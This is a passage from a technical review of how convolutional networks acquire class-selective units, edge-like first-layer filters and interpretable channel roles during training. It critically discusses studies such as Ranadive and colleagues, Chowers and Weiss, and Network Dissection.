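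These results raise the question of why selective units appear at all if a network can do without them. Leavitt and Morcos left this question open, and the most detailed study of selectivity during training began with it.

### Selectivity epoch by epoch

Ranadive and colleagues tracked the index through all 90 epochs of training in their ten ResNet-50s. Each network has an initial convolution followed by four modules, which are stacks of blocks. They measured the index for each channel at the output of every block, then averaged it over all such channels in a module: 768 in the first, 2,048 in the second and 6,144 in each of the last two.

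Class selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It stayed high in the last module, but in the first three it fell quickly for three to five epochs and then moved slowly towards a final level. The researchers had expected it to level off after the initial rise, as accuracy does. The final averages were about 0.7 in the last module, 0.4 in the third and between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first two. Morcos and colleagues had also found that selectivity increases with depth, but they had looked only at trained networks and so could not have seen the early peak.

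Ranadive and colleagues also saved a network every 1,000 batches, or ten times per epoch, to examine the first epoch more closely. The rise was visible in all modules after 2,000 batches. At 128 images per batch, that is a fifth of an epoch, or about 0.2% of a 90-epoch run. Selectivity stayed at its peak for a few thousand batches, then began to fall.

The averages thus rise during only a very short part of training. It is much less clear whether a plateau came before the rise, because there were only one or two checkpoints before selectivity was visibly higher. Checkpoints spaced 1,000 batches apart would miss all the early stages that Frankle and colleagues found in a smaller network.

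The early peak also depends on the network. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have fewer layers than ResNet-50 and a quarter as many channels at their block outputs. In these smaller networks, selectivity rose early only in the last two modules, but its final levels were nearly the same as in ResNet-50. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the first two modules lack the early rise because the networks have less depth and width. A network can evidently reach the usual final selectivity in those modules without an early peak.

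### The shortcut hypothesis

Ranadive and colleagues propose that selective units in early layers are left over from a crude strategy the network uses early in training. They argue that a new network behaves almost like a linear one, so stacking layers adds little. Early layers learn to respond to whole classes because this is the quickest way to reduce the loss, and later layers pass these responses on, helped by the shortcuts around each block. Once the deeper layers have learned to compute something better, the early layers no longer need to be selective, and most of their selectivity disappears.

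If this is right, selective units in the early layers should matter more at the start of training than at the end. To test this, the researchers took checkpoints from different epochs and progressively removed the channels of one module, either starting with the most selective or in random order. They rescaled accuracy to compare epochs and measured how well the network tolerated the removals by the area under each accuracy curve.

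In the first and third modules, removing the selective channels before the others did more damage in early epochs than in later ones. The trend was less clear in the second module. Removing channels at random did about the same damage at every epoch. The result supports the part of the hypothesis about change over time.

The comparison between selective and random channels is harder to reconcile with the idea that early layers classify images mainly through their selective channels. If they did, one would expect removing those channels to do the most damage during the peak in selectivity. But in the first three modules, removing random channels did more damage at every epoch, including the earliest ones. In the last module, removing selective channels did more damage throughout training.

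The index may explain some of this. Units that are nearly silent for most classes tend to score high, and setting a nearly silent channel to zero changes little. Morcos and colleagues found that more selective channels tended to have smaller filter weights in their CIFAR-10 network, but not in their ImageNet network. A fairer comparison would match selective and random channels by average activity. It would also help to know whether selective channels become less active after the first few epochs, since that alone could make removing them less damaging.

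The evidence for near-linearity comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely two layers match in which images from a given set they represent as similar. In six ResNet-50s, Ranadive and colleagues found that CKA between the first and last modules was high during the first few epochs, then fell and stayed low for the rest of training. CKA between the first module and the final classification layer followed the same pattern.

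High CKA means that two layers represent the same images as similar, but the computation between them may still be nonlinear. For example, if a layer has one unit that applies a ReLU to normally distributed inputs with a mean of zero, the ReLU sets half of the inputs to zero, yet the CKA between input and output is 0.73. CKA can also be low when a layer is linear. If the input has two uncorrelated features, one with 100 times the variance of the other, a linear layer that keeps only the lower-variance feature has a CKA of about 0.01 with its input.

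The shortcuts could also explain the high similarity, since a block that adds only a small F(x) leaves its input almost unchanged, whether or not F is linear. This would still fit the idea that early layers feed the classifier fairly directly at first. One could test linearity directly by fitting the best linear function of the input to the network's scores at each checkpoint and measuring how much of the scores' variation it explains.

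### Suppressing selectivity at different times

The strongest evidence that selectivity early in training matters comes from experiments in which Ranadive and colleagues applied Leavitt and Morcos's regularizer for only part of training. In most of these experiments, they regularized the first three modules but not the last, because a classifier needs selective units near its output. For the main comparison, they trained five networks per condition for 20 epochs.

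With α = −20 from the start, the selectivity peak disappeared, and accuracy was clearly lower than in an ordinary network throughout the run. It was lower on the training images as well as the validation images, so the networks were learning less rather than generalizing worse. When the same penalty began at epoch 5, after the peak, the networks did almost as well as ordinary ones. Starting it at epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 also did hardly any harm, so the penalty was damaging only when it was present during the first epoch.

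| Value of α | When the regularizer was on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | From epoch 0 or epoch 5 | About the same as without it |
| −5 | From epoch 0 | Lower than when it started at epoch 5 |
| −10 or −20 | From epoch 0 | Much lower than when it started at epoch 5 |
| −20 | From any of epochs 1 to 5 | Almost the same as without it |
| −20 | First four epochs only | Lower at first, then recovered |
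| +10 or +20 | First four epochs only | Much lower than without it |
| +1 or +5, all modules | First four epochs, or the first only | Lower than without it |

The table also helps reconcile these results with those of Leavitt and Morcos, who applied their penalty from the beginning and sometimes improved accuracy, with α between −0.1 and −2.5. Ranadive and colleagues likewise found almost no harm at −1, but a penalty at −20 is much stronger. An untrained network that gives 1,000 classes equal scores has a classification loss of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. If the mean selectivity is 0.3, the regularizer adds 20 × 0.3 = 6, almost as much again. Even so, the size of the penalty can't fully explain the harm at −20, because the same penalty did hardly any harm from epoch 1, when the classification loss was already lower.

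Leavitt and Morcos's CIFAR-10 results are harder to reconcile with the claim that networks need early selectivity. A penalty applied from the first step reduced their ResNet-20's final selectivity to a twentieth of its usual value, but accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. The penalty probably also suppressed any early rise in selectivity, though they did not plot this. Early selectivity may be more useful on ImageNet, which has 100 times as many classes, but evidently not all networks need it.

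The results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet are also hard to explain. Like ResNet-50, both performed worse with α = −20 from epoch 0 than from epoch 5, but neither has an early peak in its first two modules. The harm could come from suppressing the rise in the third module, or from an effect of the regularizer unrelated to a peak.

One such effect may come from applying the regularizer to small batches. Leavitt and Morcos computed the index separately for each training batch. They trained ResNet-18 on batches of 4,096 images from 200 classes, or about 20 images per class. Ranadive and colleagues used batches of 256 images from 1,000 classes. A random batch of that size contains about 226 classes, almost 200 of them with only one image. If they also computed the index on each batch, the regularizer was penalizing units for responding more to one image than to others, regardless of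 class. That would suppress useful features such as edges and textures, as well as class selectivity. Repeating the experiment with much larger batches, or with running averages for each class, would show how much this matters.

The experiments also lack a control for the effect of adding a large term to the loss. Rewarding selectivity in the first epoch also lowered accuracy, even at α = +1. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity by itself. Alternatively, training may be so easy to disrupt in the first epoch that many strong disturbances would do harm. A penalty of similar strength on a property unrelated to class, such as a unit's preference for the left half of the image, could help distinguish these explanations.

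Ranadive and colleagues also counted how often each network predicted each class. During the first few epochs, the network with the suppressed selectivity peak favoured a few classes more than an ordinary network did, and so did networks with extra selectivity. The effect then disappeared. The comparison rests on two networks, but it suggests that the regularizer disrupts early learning in general, because raising and suppressing selectivity both produced this bias.

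### Recovery after the regularizer is switched off

The harm from early suppression was temporary. When Ranadive and colleagues applied α = −20 for only the first four epochs, accuracy returned to that of an ordinary network by around epoch 20. They call the start of training a critical period for selectivity, but researchers usually use that term for a period when a temporary defect lowers final accuracy even after it is removed, as happened in some experiments with blurred images.

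When the penalty stayed on, however, the early epochs had a lasting effect. A network with α = −20 from epoch 0 had still not recovered after 60 epochs, while one with the same penalty from epoch 1 did almost as well as an ordinary network over the shorter runs. Both had the same loss function after the first epoch, so the difference must come from their state at the end of that epoch. Plausibly, the penalty makes good weights hard to find but not hard to keep.

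This conclusion is narrower than that of Ranadive and colleagues, who conclude that early selectivity is essential to successful training. A network without selectivity in its first four epochs can still train successfully if it is allowed to become selective later. Ranadive and colleagues report only accuracy for this run, so we don't know how selectivity changed as the network recovered. A delayed peak in selectivity just after the penalty ended, followed by a rise in accuracy, would support the shortcut hypothesis. Recovery without a peak would suggest that the penalty had only delayed learning.

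Leavitt and Morcos had earlier tried increasing the regularizer's strength from zero to its full value over the first five epochs. The results were much like those with constant strength. When they rewarded selectivity, the gradual start reduced the damage slightly but left most of it, so some of the harm did come from the early epochs.

### From module averages to single units

Module averages reveal little about individual units. If a module's average falls from 0.5 to 0.3, every unit may have lost 0.2, or 40% of them may have dropped to zero while the others kept the selectivity they acquired in the first epoch. Or each unit may still separate its strongest class from the rest as well as before but respond more to every class, like the unit in the first table whose score fell to 0.33. Ranadive and colleagues do not publish the distributions or class means that would distinguish these cases.

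A fall in average selectivity could hide a rise in some of the layer's units. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found a similar split when they compared trained models of different sizes. Units whose responses recur in independently trained models, which they call Rosetta neurons, were more selective in larger models, while the other units remained less selective.

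The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall by about 60%. Average selectivity over all units could then fall even while the selective group became more selective. The comparison was across model sizes, not training time, and the vision models were mostly transformers, so the result is only an example of how a selective group and the full set of units can change differently.

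The most direct evidence about single units is in an appendix to Leavitt and Morcos's paper. They were concerned that rewarding selectivity might lock each unit into the class it preferred at initialization, so they recorded whether units changed their preferred class during training. Nearly 100% of units did so at least once, with or without the reward, in both the ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet and the ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10.

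A single change in a unit's preferred class is not surprising, because a random filter's preference among 200 classes is practically a matter of chance, and one switch in the first epoch is enough to count. The figure is more informative for the ResNet-20, which has only ten classes. If a unit's final preference were unrelated to its initial one, about one unit in ten would end with the class it started with. Nearly all units changed at least once, so most of that tenth would have left their first class and later returned to it.

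The index doesn't depend on which class a unit prefers, so it would miss a change in preferred class entirely. A unit could score 0.6 at every checkpoint but prefer buses at one and ambulances at the next. Some switches will be trivial, because noise alone can change the preferred class of a unit that responds almost equally to two classes. To find out whether units settle on a class, one would need to know when each switch happened and how large the gap was between the top two classes. Leavitt and Morcos count a unit that last switched in epoch 2 in the same category as one that was still switching in epoch 80.

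Single channels may also be the wrong things to follow. The vision-science abstract *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* compares individual units with principal components, the directions along which a layer's responses vary most, in ResNet-50s during training on ImageNet. The researchers took the components from the finished network and measured how far each had developed at every epoch. The components developed in a clear order, starting with those that carry the most variance. A direction that spans many channels can therefore emerge at a fairly well-defined time, however those channels develop individually.

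### Selectivity later in training

Recent studies have followed other kinds of selectivity beyond the first few epochs. In the vision transformer that *IRIS* examines, the early layers are the most selective for edge orientation, and they became selective very early in training. The later layers gradually lost their orientation selectivity, while the middle layers ended with more orientation-selective units than an untrained network has. As with class selectivity in ResNet-50, the direction of change depended on depth, but the loss was much slower. Orientation is a simpler property than class, and the architecture is different, so the two time courses may have different causes.

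A different form of class selectivity appears near the end of very long training runs. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) examines the terminal phase, when a network continues training after it already classifies nearly all its training images correctly. In fc6, a fully connected layer near the output, between 51% and 79% of units responded to at least some images of certain classes but to no images of others.

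The class selectivity index is rather insensitive to this change. A unit that is silent for half of the classes and responds equally to the other half scores only about 0.33, even though it separates the two groups perfectly. The index can therefore fall late in training without the unit's responses becoming less orderly.

In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) provide some indirect evidence that such patterns last. They studied which changes to a network's weights leave its outputs the same on a given set of images. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for many images allows many such changes, because its incoming weights affect the network's outputs only for the images that activate it. They found large sets of these changes in small fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, and much of the freedom to change weights came from units that respond to only some of the images.

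They then compared stages of training. Of the harmless directions present when the networks first reached a training error of 0.1%, between 99.3% and 99.9% remained at epoch 500, and new ones had appeared. If the images each unit responded to had kept changing, many of these directions should have disappeared or changed too. It seems that, in these networks at least, a unit that has stopped responding to a group of images late in training usually doesn't respond to them again.

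## Edge-like filters in the first layer

Unlike later layers, the first layer receives the image itself, so its channels can change only when its own filters do, and displaying the weights as small pictures shows much of what each channel responds to. At initialization, the pictures look like coloured noise. In a trained network, many show light and dark stripes that fade towards the border, others show blobs of colour, and a few are almost uniform. Researchers can track this change across the whole layer or in individual filters, either by fitting a formula to a filter's weights or by testing its channel with striped images.

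### Fitting a Gabor function

The usual formula for a striped filter is the Gabor function, a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope:

G(x, y) = A · exp(−u²/(2σ_u²) − v²/(2σ_v²)) · cos(2πfu + φ),

with u = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ and v = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ.

The envelope is centred at (x₀, y₀), and σ_u and σ_v are its widths across and along the stripes. The angle θ sets the orientation, f is the spatial frequency in light-dark cycles per pixel, and A is the strength. The phase φ shifts the stripes within the envelope. At φ = 0, a stripe is centred in the envelope, and the filter responds best to a line. At φ = 90°, the boundary between a light and a dark stripe lies at the centre, and the filter responds best to an edge.

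A program fits the function by adjusting these eight parameters to minimize the sum of squared differences between G and the filter's weights. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) did this for the 64 first-layer filters, each 7×7 pixels, of a network they had trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They kept the 48 filters with the best fits, whose correlation with their fitted Gabor functions averaged 0.926. At that correlation, the function accounts for about 86% of the variation among a filter's weights. Some filters had more complicated shapes that no Gabor function matched well.

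There is no standard for how good a fit must be for a filter to count as Gabor-like. For a series of checkpoints, a fixed correlation threshold is better than keeping the best 48 filters, which would select 48 even from an untrained network. But the meaning of a given correlation depends on the size of the filter. A linear formula with eight adjustable parameters would account for about 8/49, or 16%, of the variation in the weights of a random 7×7 filter, and the Gabor function would probably do better because its parameters also change its shape. For a 3×3 filter, the same calculation gives 8/9, or 89%, so a good fit to a filter that small is almost no evidence of stripes. A sensible criterion would be to fit the function to many untrained filters of the same size and count a trained filter as Gabor-like only if it fits better than, say, 99% of them.

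Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, fitted a simple Gabor-like function to every filter in every layer of three trained networks: ResNet-50, AlexNet (an eight-layer network from 2012) and VGG16 (a plain stack of layers with 3×3 filters). In AlexNet's first layer, the median root-mean-square error was under 0.04, about the error that 6% noise produced in a perfect Gabor-like filter. The worst fits were to filters that were flat or had no visible structure. Errors were smaller in later layers, and they concluded that all layers learn Gabor-like filters.

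The evidence for later layers is weak because the fitting error depends on the size of the weights unless one first rescales the filters. A common initialization gives 3×3 filters with 512 input channels a standard deviation of about 0.02. Approximating every one of these random weights as zero would give an error of about 0.02, roughly the level that Hadji and Wildes count as a good fit in AlexNet's later layers. They report no fits to random filters that would show whether trained filters fit better.

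### Testing channels with striped images

The alternative to fitting weights is to show the network gratings (striped images) at many angles and record each channel's response r(θ). *IRIS*, the study of a vision transformer, uses the index

OSI = |Σ r(θ) · e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ),

where the sums run over the tested angles. The factor of 2 makes 0° and 180° count as the same orientation. A channel with responses of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 to gratings at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° scores 0.5. One that responds equally to all angles scores 0, and one that responds to a single angle scores 1.

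To test whether a unit's score is higher than chance, *IRIS* shuffles the angles many times and counts the unit as selective if its score is higher than at least about 95% of the shuffled scores. An untrained filter can pass this test because its response usually varies smoothly with the angle, and shuffling destroys that smoothness, which tends to lower the score. The share of selective units is therefore informative only when compared with the share in an untrained network, which *IRIS* also provides.

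After training, some first-layer filters are not selective for orientation. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, trained 16 versions of AlexNet with two parallel streams and scored each first-layer filter from 0 to 1 for orientation and for colour. One red-selective filter scored 0.99 for colour and 0.03 for orientation, while an obliquely striped filter scored 0.001 for colour and 0.77 for orientation. The two scores were negatively correlated, and the colour filters tended to be tuned to lower spatial frequencies. In one network, 11 of the 128 filters were flat. The share of Gabor-like filters should therefore level off well below 100% during training, and a filter that never develops stripes may have become selective for colour.

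How much a filter appears to change also depends on the measure. Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, describes two filters with near-vertical stripes. Their preferred angles differ by less than half a degree, but their phases are 154° apart, so one is nearly the negative of the other. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the distance between their weights was 0.84. When Tamura compared only how much of each spatial frequency the filters contained, the distance was 0.002. If a filter's stripes moved sideways by half a cycle between two checkpoints, the first measure would show an almost complete change and the second would show none.

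A striped filter isn't necessarily a reliable edge detector. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested whether any single unit in a trained network could tell edges at a given angle from random noise. Units in the second layer could not do this reliably, but from the third layer on, there was usually at least one unit per angle that was right at least 90% of the time. One likely reason is that a single striped filter's response depends on the edge's exact position and changes sign when the edge's light and dark sides are swapped. Later layers can combine several filters to remove this dependence.

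### The energy profile of a whole layer

Fits and gratings describe single filters, but Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how strongly the whole first layer responds to each spatial frequency. They began with the principal components of small patches of the training images, which are patterns u₁, u₂ and so on, ordered from most to least by how much the patches vary along them. In natural images, each pattern has roughly one spatial frequency, and the first patterns mostly have low frequencies because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

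For a layer with K filters w₁ to w_K, the energy of component i is

e_i = √[ (1/K) · Σ (w_k·u_i)² ],

where the sum runs over the filters. The list of all the e_i is the energy profile. A layer of 3×3 filters with three colour slices has 27 components and so 27 numbers in its profile. An untrained layer has a nearly flat profile. Training produces one that is highest at intermediate frequencies and low at both ends.

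The profile hardly depends on the random start, the number of filters or even the labels. The table gives the correlations between profiles for VGG11, an 11-layer relative of VGG16. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and CelebA contains photos of celebrities' faces.

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random initializations | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
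| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The most surprising result comes from Chowers and Weiss's experiment with random labels. The network could only memorize the training images, so filters for intermediate frequencies can't have helped it recognize objects, yet it learned almost the same profile. The properties of the images evidently matter more than the task. In *Scratching the Surface*, Jorgenson, Heine and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the sharpness, noise and colours of the training images show up in first-layer filters, so a network trained on blurred images should learn different filters.

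Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random initial weights and trained only the rest. In deep VGG networks on CIFAR-10, loss and accuracy were almost the same as with ordinary training. These networks didn't need to learn edge-like filters, much as Leavitt and Morcos's networks hardly needed class-selective units.

This result may not carry over to networks with larger filters. A 3×3 colour patch has 27 numbers, so 64 random filters can preserve all the information in it, and later layers can build their own edge detectors from the outputs. ResNet-50's first layer also has 64 filters, but its patches contain 147 numbers. If those filters were random and frozen, more than half of the directions in each patch would have no effect on the layer's output at that position. Some of the lost information would survive in overlapping patches, but it would be harder to recover.

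A different measurement supports the finding that the first layer avoids low frequencies. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) compares the frequency content of VGG11's filters before and after training. On ImageNet, the filters shifted towards low frequencies in every layer except the first. On CIFAR-10, they did so in layers 2 to 6 but not in layers 1, 7 and 8. Averaging over all the convolutional layers would therefore hide the first layer's different behaviour.

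### How the profile changes in a linear network

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a network with a single layer of filters and no nonlinear step. Its output is the sum of all the filters' responses, averaged over the image, and training changes only the filters. Because the output depends only on the sum of the filters, every filter has the same gradient and changes by the same amount at each step, so the analysis only has to follow the mean filter.

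Let a(t) be the mean filter's weight on one component after t steps. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

a(t) = (1 − hL²) · a(t−1) + h·b,

where h is the step size, L is the component's strength in the training patches and b measures how well the component predicts the labels. Starting from a(0) = 0, the solution is a(t) = b · [1 − (1 − hL²)^t] / L².

Chowers and Weiss assume that single components carry no real information about the labels. They found correlations close to zero in CIFAR-10 and in a ten-class part of ImageNet. In that case b comes only from chance correlations in a finite training set, and the typical size of these is proportional to L. Substituting this for b gives the energy profile after t steps:

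e ∝ [1 − (1 − hL²)^t] / L.

The table shows this for a strong component (L = 1) and a weak one (L = 0.1), both with a step size of 0.1.

| Step t | Strong component | Weak component | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 6.32 | 1 to 6.3 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1 to 10 |

The strong component reaches 90% of its final value after 22 steps, whereas the weak one needs about 2,300. Both grow fastest at the first step and then slow down, so neither has a plateau or a sudden rise. In the limit, energy is inversely proportional to strength, so the layer cancels differences in strength between components. This is called whitening, and it removes correlation between responses at different positions. Real networks whiten only partially. In trained networks, the correlation between first-layer outputs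 ten pixels apart was around 0.2, compared with more than 0.5 for the original pixels or the outputs of random filters.

The formula also explains the peak at intermediate frequencies. For small steps, the component with the most energy at step t is the one whose strength is closest to 1.12/√(ht). The peak starts at the strongest components, which have low frequencies, and moves towards weaker ones, but reaching a component half as strong takes four times as many steps. A falling learning rate slows the peak further. With the schedule Fel and colleagues used, the first 30 of 90 epochs account for about 90% of the sum of all step sizes. In this model, the strength at the peak would fall by a factor of about 5.5 between epochs 1 and 30 but by only another 5% in the last 60 epochs, so the profile would appear to have settled long before it reached its limit.

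Chowers and Weiss compared the formula with trained networks, choosing the value of t that gave the best match for each one. The correlations between the formula and the networks averaged 0.90 for ImageNet models, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA, against about 0.1 for an untrained layer. They also tested the assumption about labels by replacing CIFAR-10's classes with ten groups of images, sorted by their energy in the 15th component. With labels that depended on this one component, the correlation between the profiles from true and random labels fell to about zero.

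These results support the formula as a description of finished networks. They are weaker evidence about how the profile changes during training, because Chowers and Weiss didn't compare the formula with a series of checkpoints. The fitted t is a free parameter and need not match the number of steps the network took. A simple test would be to fit t separately at each checkpoint. If the formula describes training, the fitted values should rise in proportion to the sum of the learning rates used so far.

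### What the formula leaves out

The energy profile sums the contributions of all filters, and it stays the same if the filters are rotated among themselves. Suppose a layer has two filters, V with vertical stripes and H with horizontal stripes. Replacing them with (V + H)/√2 and (V − H)/√2 gives two plaids that respond equally to vertical and horizontal stripes, but it doesn't change the energy profile. A layer could therefore reach its final profile in the first epoch, while its filters took another 50 to change from plaids to stripes. Each filter could also acquire its stripes suddenly while the profile changed smoothly.

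We can't use the linear network to determine which of these happens, because its filters all move by the same amount and the differences between them stay as they were at initialization. If the initial weights are very small, training ends with 64 near-copies of one filter. This resembles the symmetric plateau of two-layer theory more than it resembles a real first layer. The wide student networks of Zhou and colleagues went through a similar collective stage before they specialized. A smoothly changing energy profile therefore doesn't rule out an abrupt change in single filters later.

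Training only one layer also partly explains the lack of a plateau. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, trained linear networks to reproduce 32×32 patches of natural images. The networks learned the principal components one after another, strongest first. The learning of each component followed an S-shaped curve whose sharpness depended on the number of layers.

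The S-shape arises because a component's effect on the output is now a product of weights from different layers. In a two-layer version with equal factors, the product s grows at the rate 2L²s(1 − s). This rate is close to zero when s is close to zero, so smaller initial weights delay the rise. Benjamin and colleagues made the initial weights 100 times smaller than usual. With two layers, this makes the initial s 10,000 times smaller and delays the rise by 4.6/L², while the rise from 10% to 90% takes only 2.2/L². A component can therefore plateau and then rise fairly quickly without any symmetry between units, and a checkpoint study would need to examine single filters to distinguish this pattern from specialization.

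The formula also does not explain why filters become localized and oriented. A Gabor function has a limited envelope because it combines waves of similar frequencies whose phases line up in one place. The energy profile measures how much of each component the filters contain, but not how the components line up within a filter.

Hadji and Wildes offer an explanation based on convolution itself. Applying any filter to an infinite pattern of stripes changes only their strength and phase. Stripes are therefore a natural basis for describing what convolution does, and confining them to a small window produces Gabor-like filters. They point out that this would also explain why an early model with a different learning rule developed oriented filters from pure noise.

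The argument shows that Gabor-like filters are convenient, but not that gradient descent must find them. Filters that each copied a single pixel could also represent every patch, and the frozen random filters worked well on CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks can also develop localized weights, so convolution can't be the only cause. Since the argument doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, it doesn't predict when or how quickly the filters should appear.

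### Orientation and frequency at successive checkpoints

No published study seems to have fitted Gabor functions to a convolutional network's filters at successive checkpoints. Bertoni and colleagues, Hadji and Wildes, and Tamura all describe trained networks. *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems* (2020) has pictures of the first-layer filters of AlexNet and ResNet-18 as they develop from one random initialization, but it doesn't measure the filters' shapes. Its numerical results are the networks' accuracy on images with only high or only low spatial frequencies, at epochs 0, 1, 5, 30, 70 and 120 for AlexNet. That accuracy depends on all the layers, so it doesn't establish when the first layer changed.

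The evidence on sensitivity to orientation is better, though much of it comes from small networks. Benjamin and colleagues defined a layer's sensitivity as the sum of its units' squared changes in response to a small change in a grating's angle. After training on ImageNet, VGG16, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in natural images. Untrained versions didn't show this pattern. When the researchers rotated all the training images by 45°, the convolutional networks became more sensitive to oblique angles but kept some of their extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical. The researchers traced part of this remaining sensitivity to the way some networks pool responses over a square grid.

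They measured these large networks only before and after training. Their results on orientation during training come from a three-layer ReLU network that learned to sort gratings into 60 groups by angle. In one condition, the most common angle was three times as frequent as the angle perpendicular to it. The first layer's sensitivity increased earliest for the common angles. These angles also gave the network more information about the labels, but the preference for them remained when the researchers added label noise to cancel this advantage. How often a feature occurs therefore affects when the first layer learns it, separately from how useful it is.

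This measure can't show whether individual units become selective suddenly or gradually. A layer's sensitivity to vertical edges doubles if twice as many units respond to them, or if the same units each respond about 1.4 times as strongly.

*IRIS* computes the orientation index for each neuron at each checkpoint, so its data can separate these cases. But the published curves show only the mean index and the share of selective neurons in each layer, which isn't enough to tell how quickly a typical neuron in the early layers became selective or whether it kept its preferred angle.

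The most direct evidence that units keep their orientation comes from a network without shared filters. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023), the units lie on a sheet, each with its own weights, and neighbouring units tend to learn similar ones. The researchers tested the first layer with gratings at eight angles and mapped each unit's preferred angle across the sheet. The map emerged in the first training epochs and then remained stable. Since each point on the map is one unit, a stable map means that most units kept roughly the angle they acquired early. This fits the definition of commitment, at least when measured in whole epochs. However, neighbouring units may help each unit keep its preferred angle. The researchers found no orderly arrangement of preferred angles in ordinary convolutional networks, so filters there lack this influence from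 neighbours and could change orientation more easily.

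## Following the role of a single channel

An angle, a frequency or a colour describes much of what a first-layer filter responds to. A channel in a deeper layer may respond to grass, dogs' faces or wheels. Its weights combine hundreds of input channels, so plotting them reveals little about its role. Researchers instead infer the role from the images that activate the channel. To follow the role through training, they repeat the same procedure at every checkpoint. Which procedure they choose affects whether the channel seems to change suddenly.

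### Four ways to name a role

The simplest way to study a channel's role is to look at the images that activate it most. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed the top nine validation images for each channel, along with a picture of the part of each image that caused the response. To make these pictures, they set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, down to the pixels. For one fifth-layer channel, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the pictures showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background. However, the top nine images out of 50,000 don't show what causes a channel's weaker responses, which may be something quite different.

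Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming. They assembled a collection of images with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with those of each concept:

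IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them).

Suppose a unit's regions cover 5,000 pixels, snow covers 20,000, and the two overlap on 3,000. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 3,000/22,000 ≈ 0.14. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and they label it with the concept that has the highest IoU. The unit in the example would be a snow detector if no other concept scored higher, even though its regions miss 85% of the snow.

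Because the activation level is set separately for each unit, doubling all of a unit's responses or adding a constant to them doesn't change its IoU. Adding a constant does change the class selectivity index. But the IoU depends only on a unit's strongest responses, and it works poorly for large regions. If a unit's regions cover 0.5% of the relevant pixels, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if all of the unit's regions fall inside it. A concept missing from the collection can't become a label. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels.

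*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels units without needing labelled image regions. It uses CLIP, a pair of models that convert images and phrases into vectors whose inner products are large when the image and phrase match. Each concept gets a list of inner products, one per image, and each unit gets a list of its activations on the same images, averaged over positions. The unit is labelled with the concept whose list is most similar to the unit's list. Users can choose any words as concepts. However, averaging discards the location of the response, so a car detector and a road detector will have similar lists if cars nearly always appear on roads. Measuring overlap with labelled regions could separate them. Any mistakes CLIP makes about the images also affect the labels.

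Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, place units on a map instead of naming them. Their system, ConceptEvo, records which ten of about 120,000 images activate each unit most. It learns a vector for each unit in a trained base network so that units that share top images have similar vectors. It then learns a vector for each image so that each unit's vector is close to the average of its top images' vectors. A unit from any other network or checkpoint gets the average of its top images' vectors.

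The map can represent roles that have no name, but it depends on the base network, so a role absent from that network may have no suitable place on the map. A unit that responds to two unrelated things is placed between them, possibly among units it has little in common with. To test the map, Park and colleagues showed 260 people groups of neighbouring units with an unrelated unit mixed in. Even when the units came from different networks and epochs, people distinguished the neighbours from the unrelated unit well, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

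All four methods assume that a single channel is worth describing. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaced each channel with a mixture of all of them. The rotated layer contained the same information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had evidently aligned many concepts with single channels. The alignment was weaker in a network with batch normalization, which Bau and colleagues suggest helps a network rotate its channels during training. If so, a channel in a ResNet could lose its role while the layer as a whole still represented the same concept.

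### When a unit's picture changes suddenly

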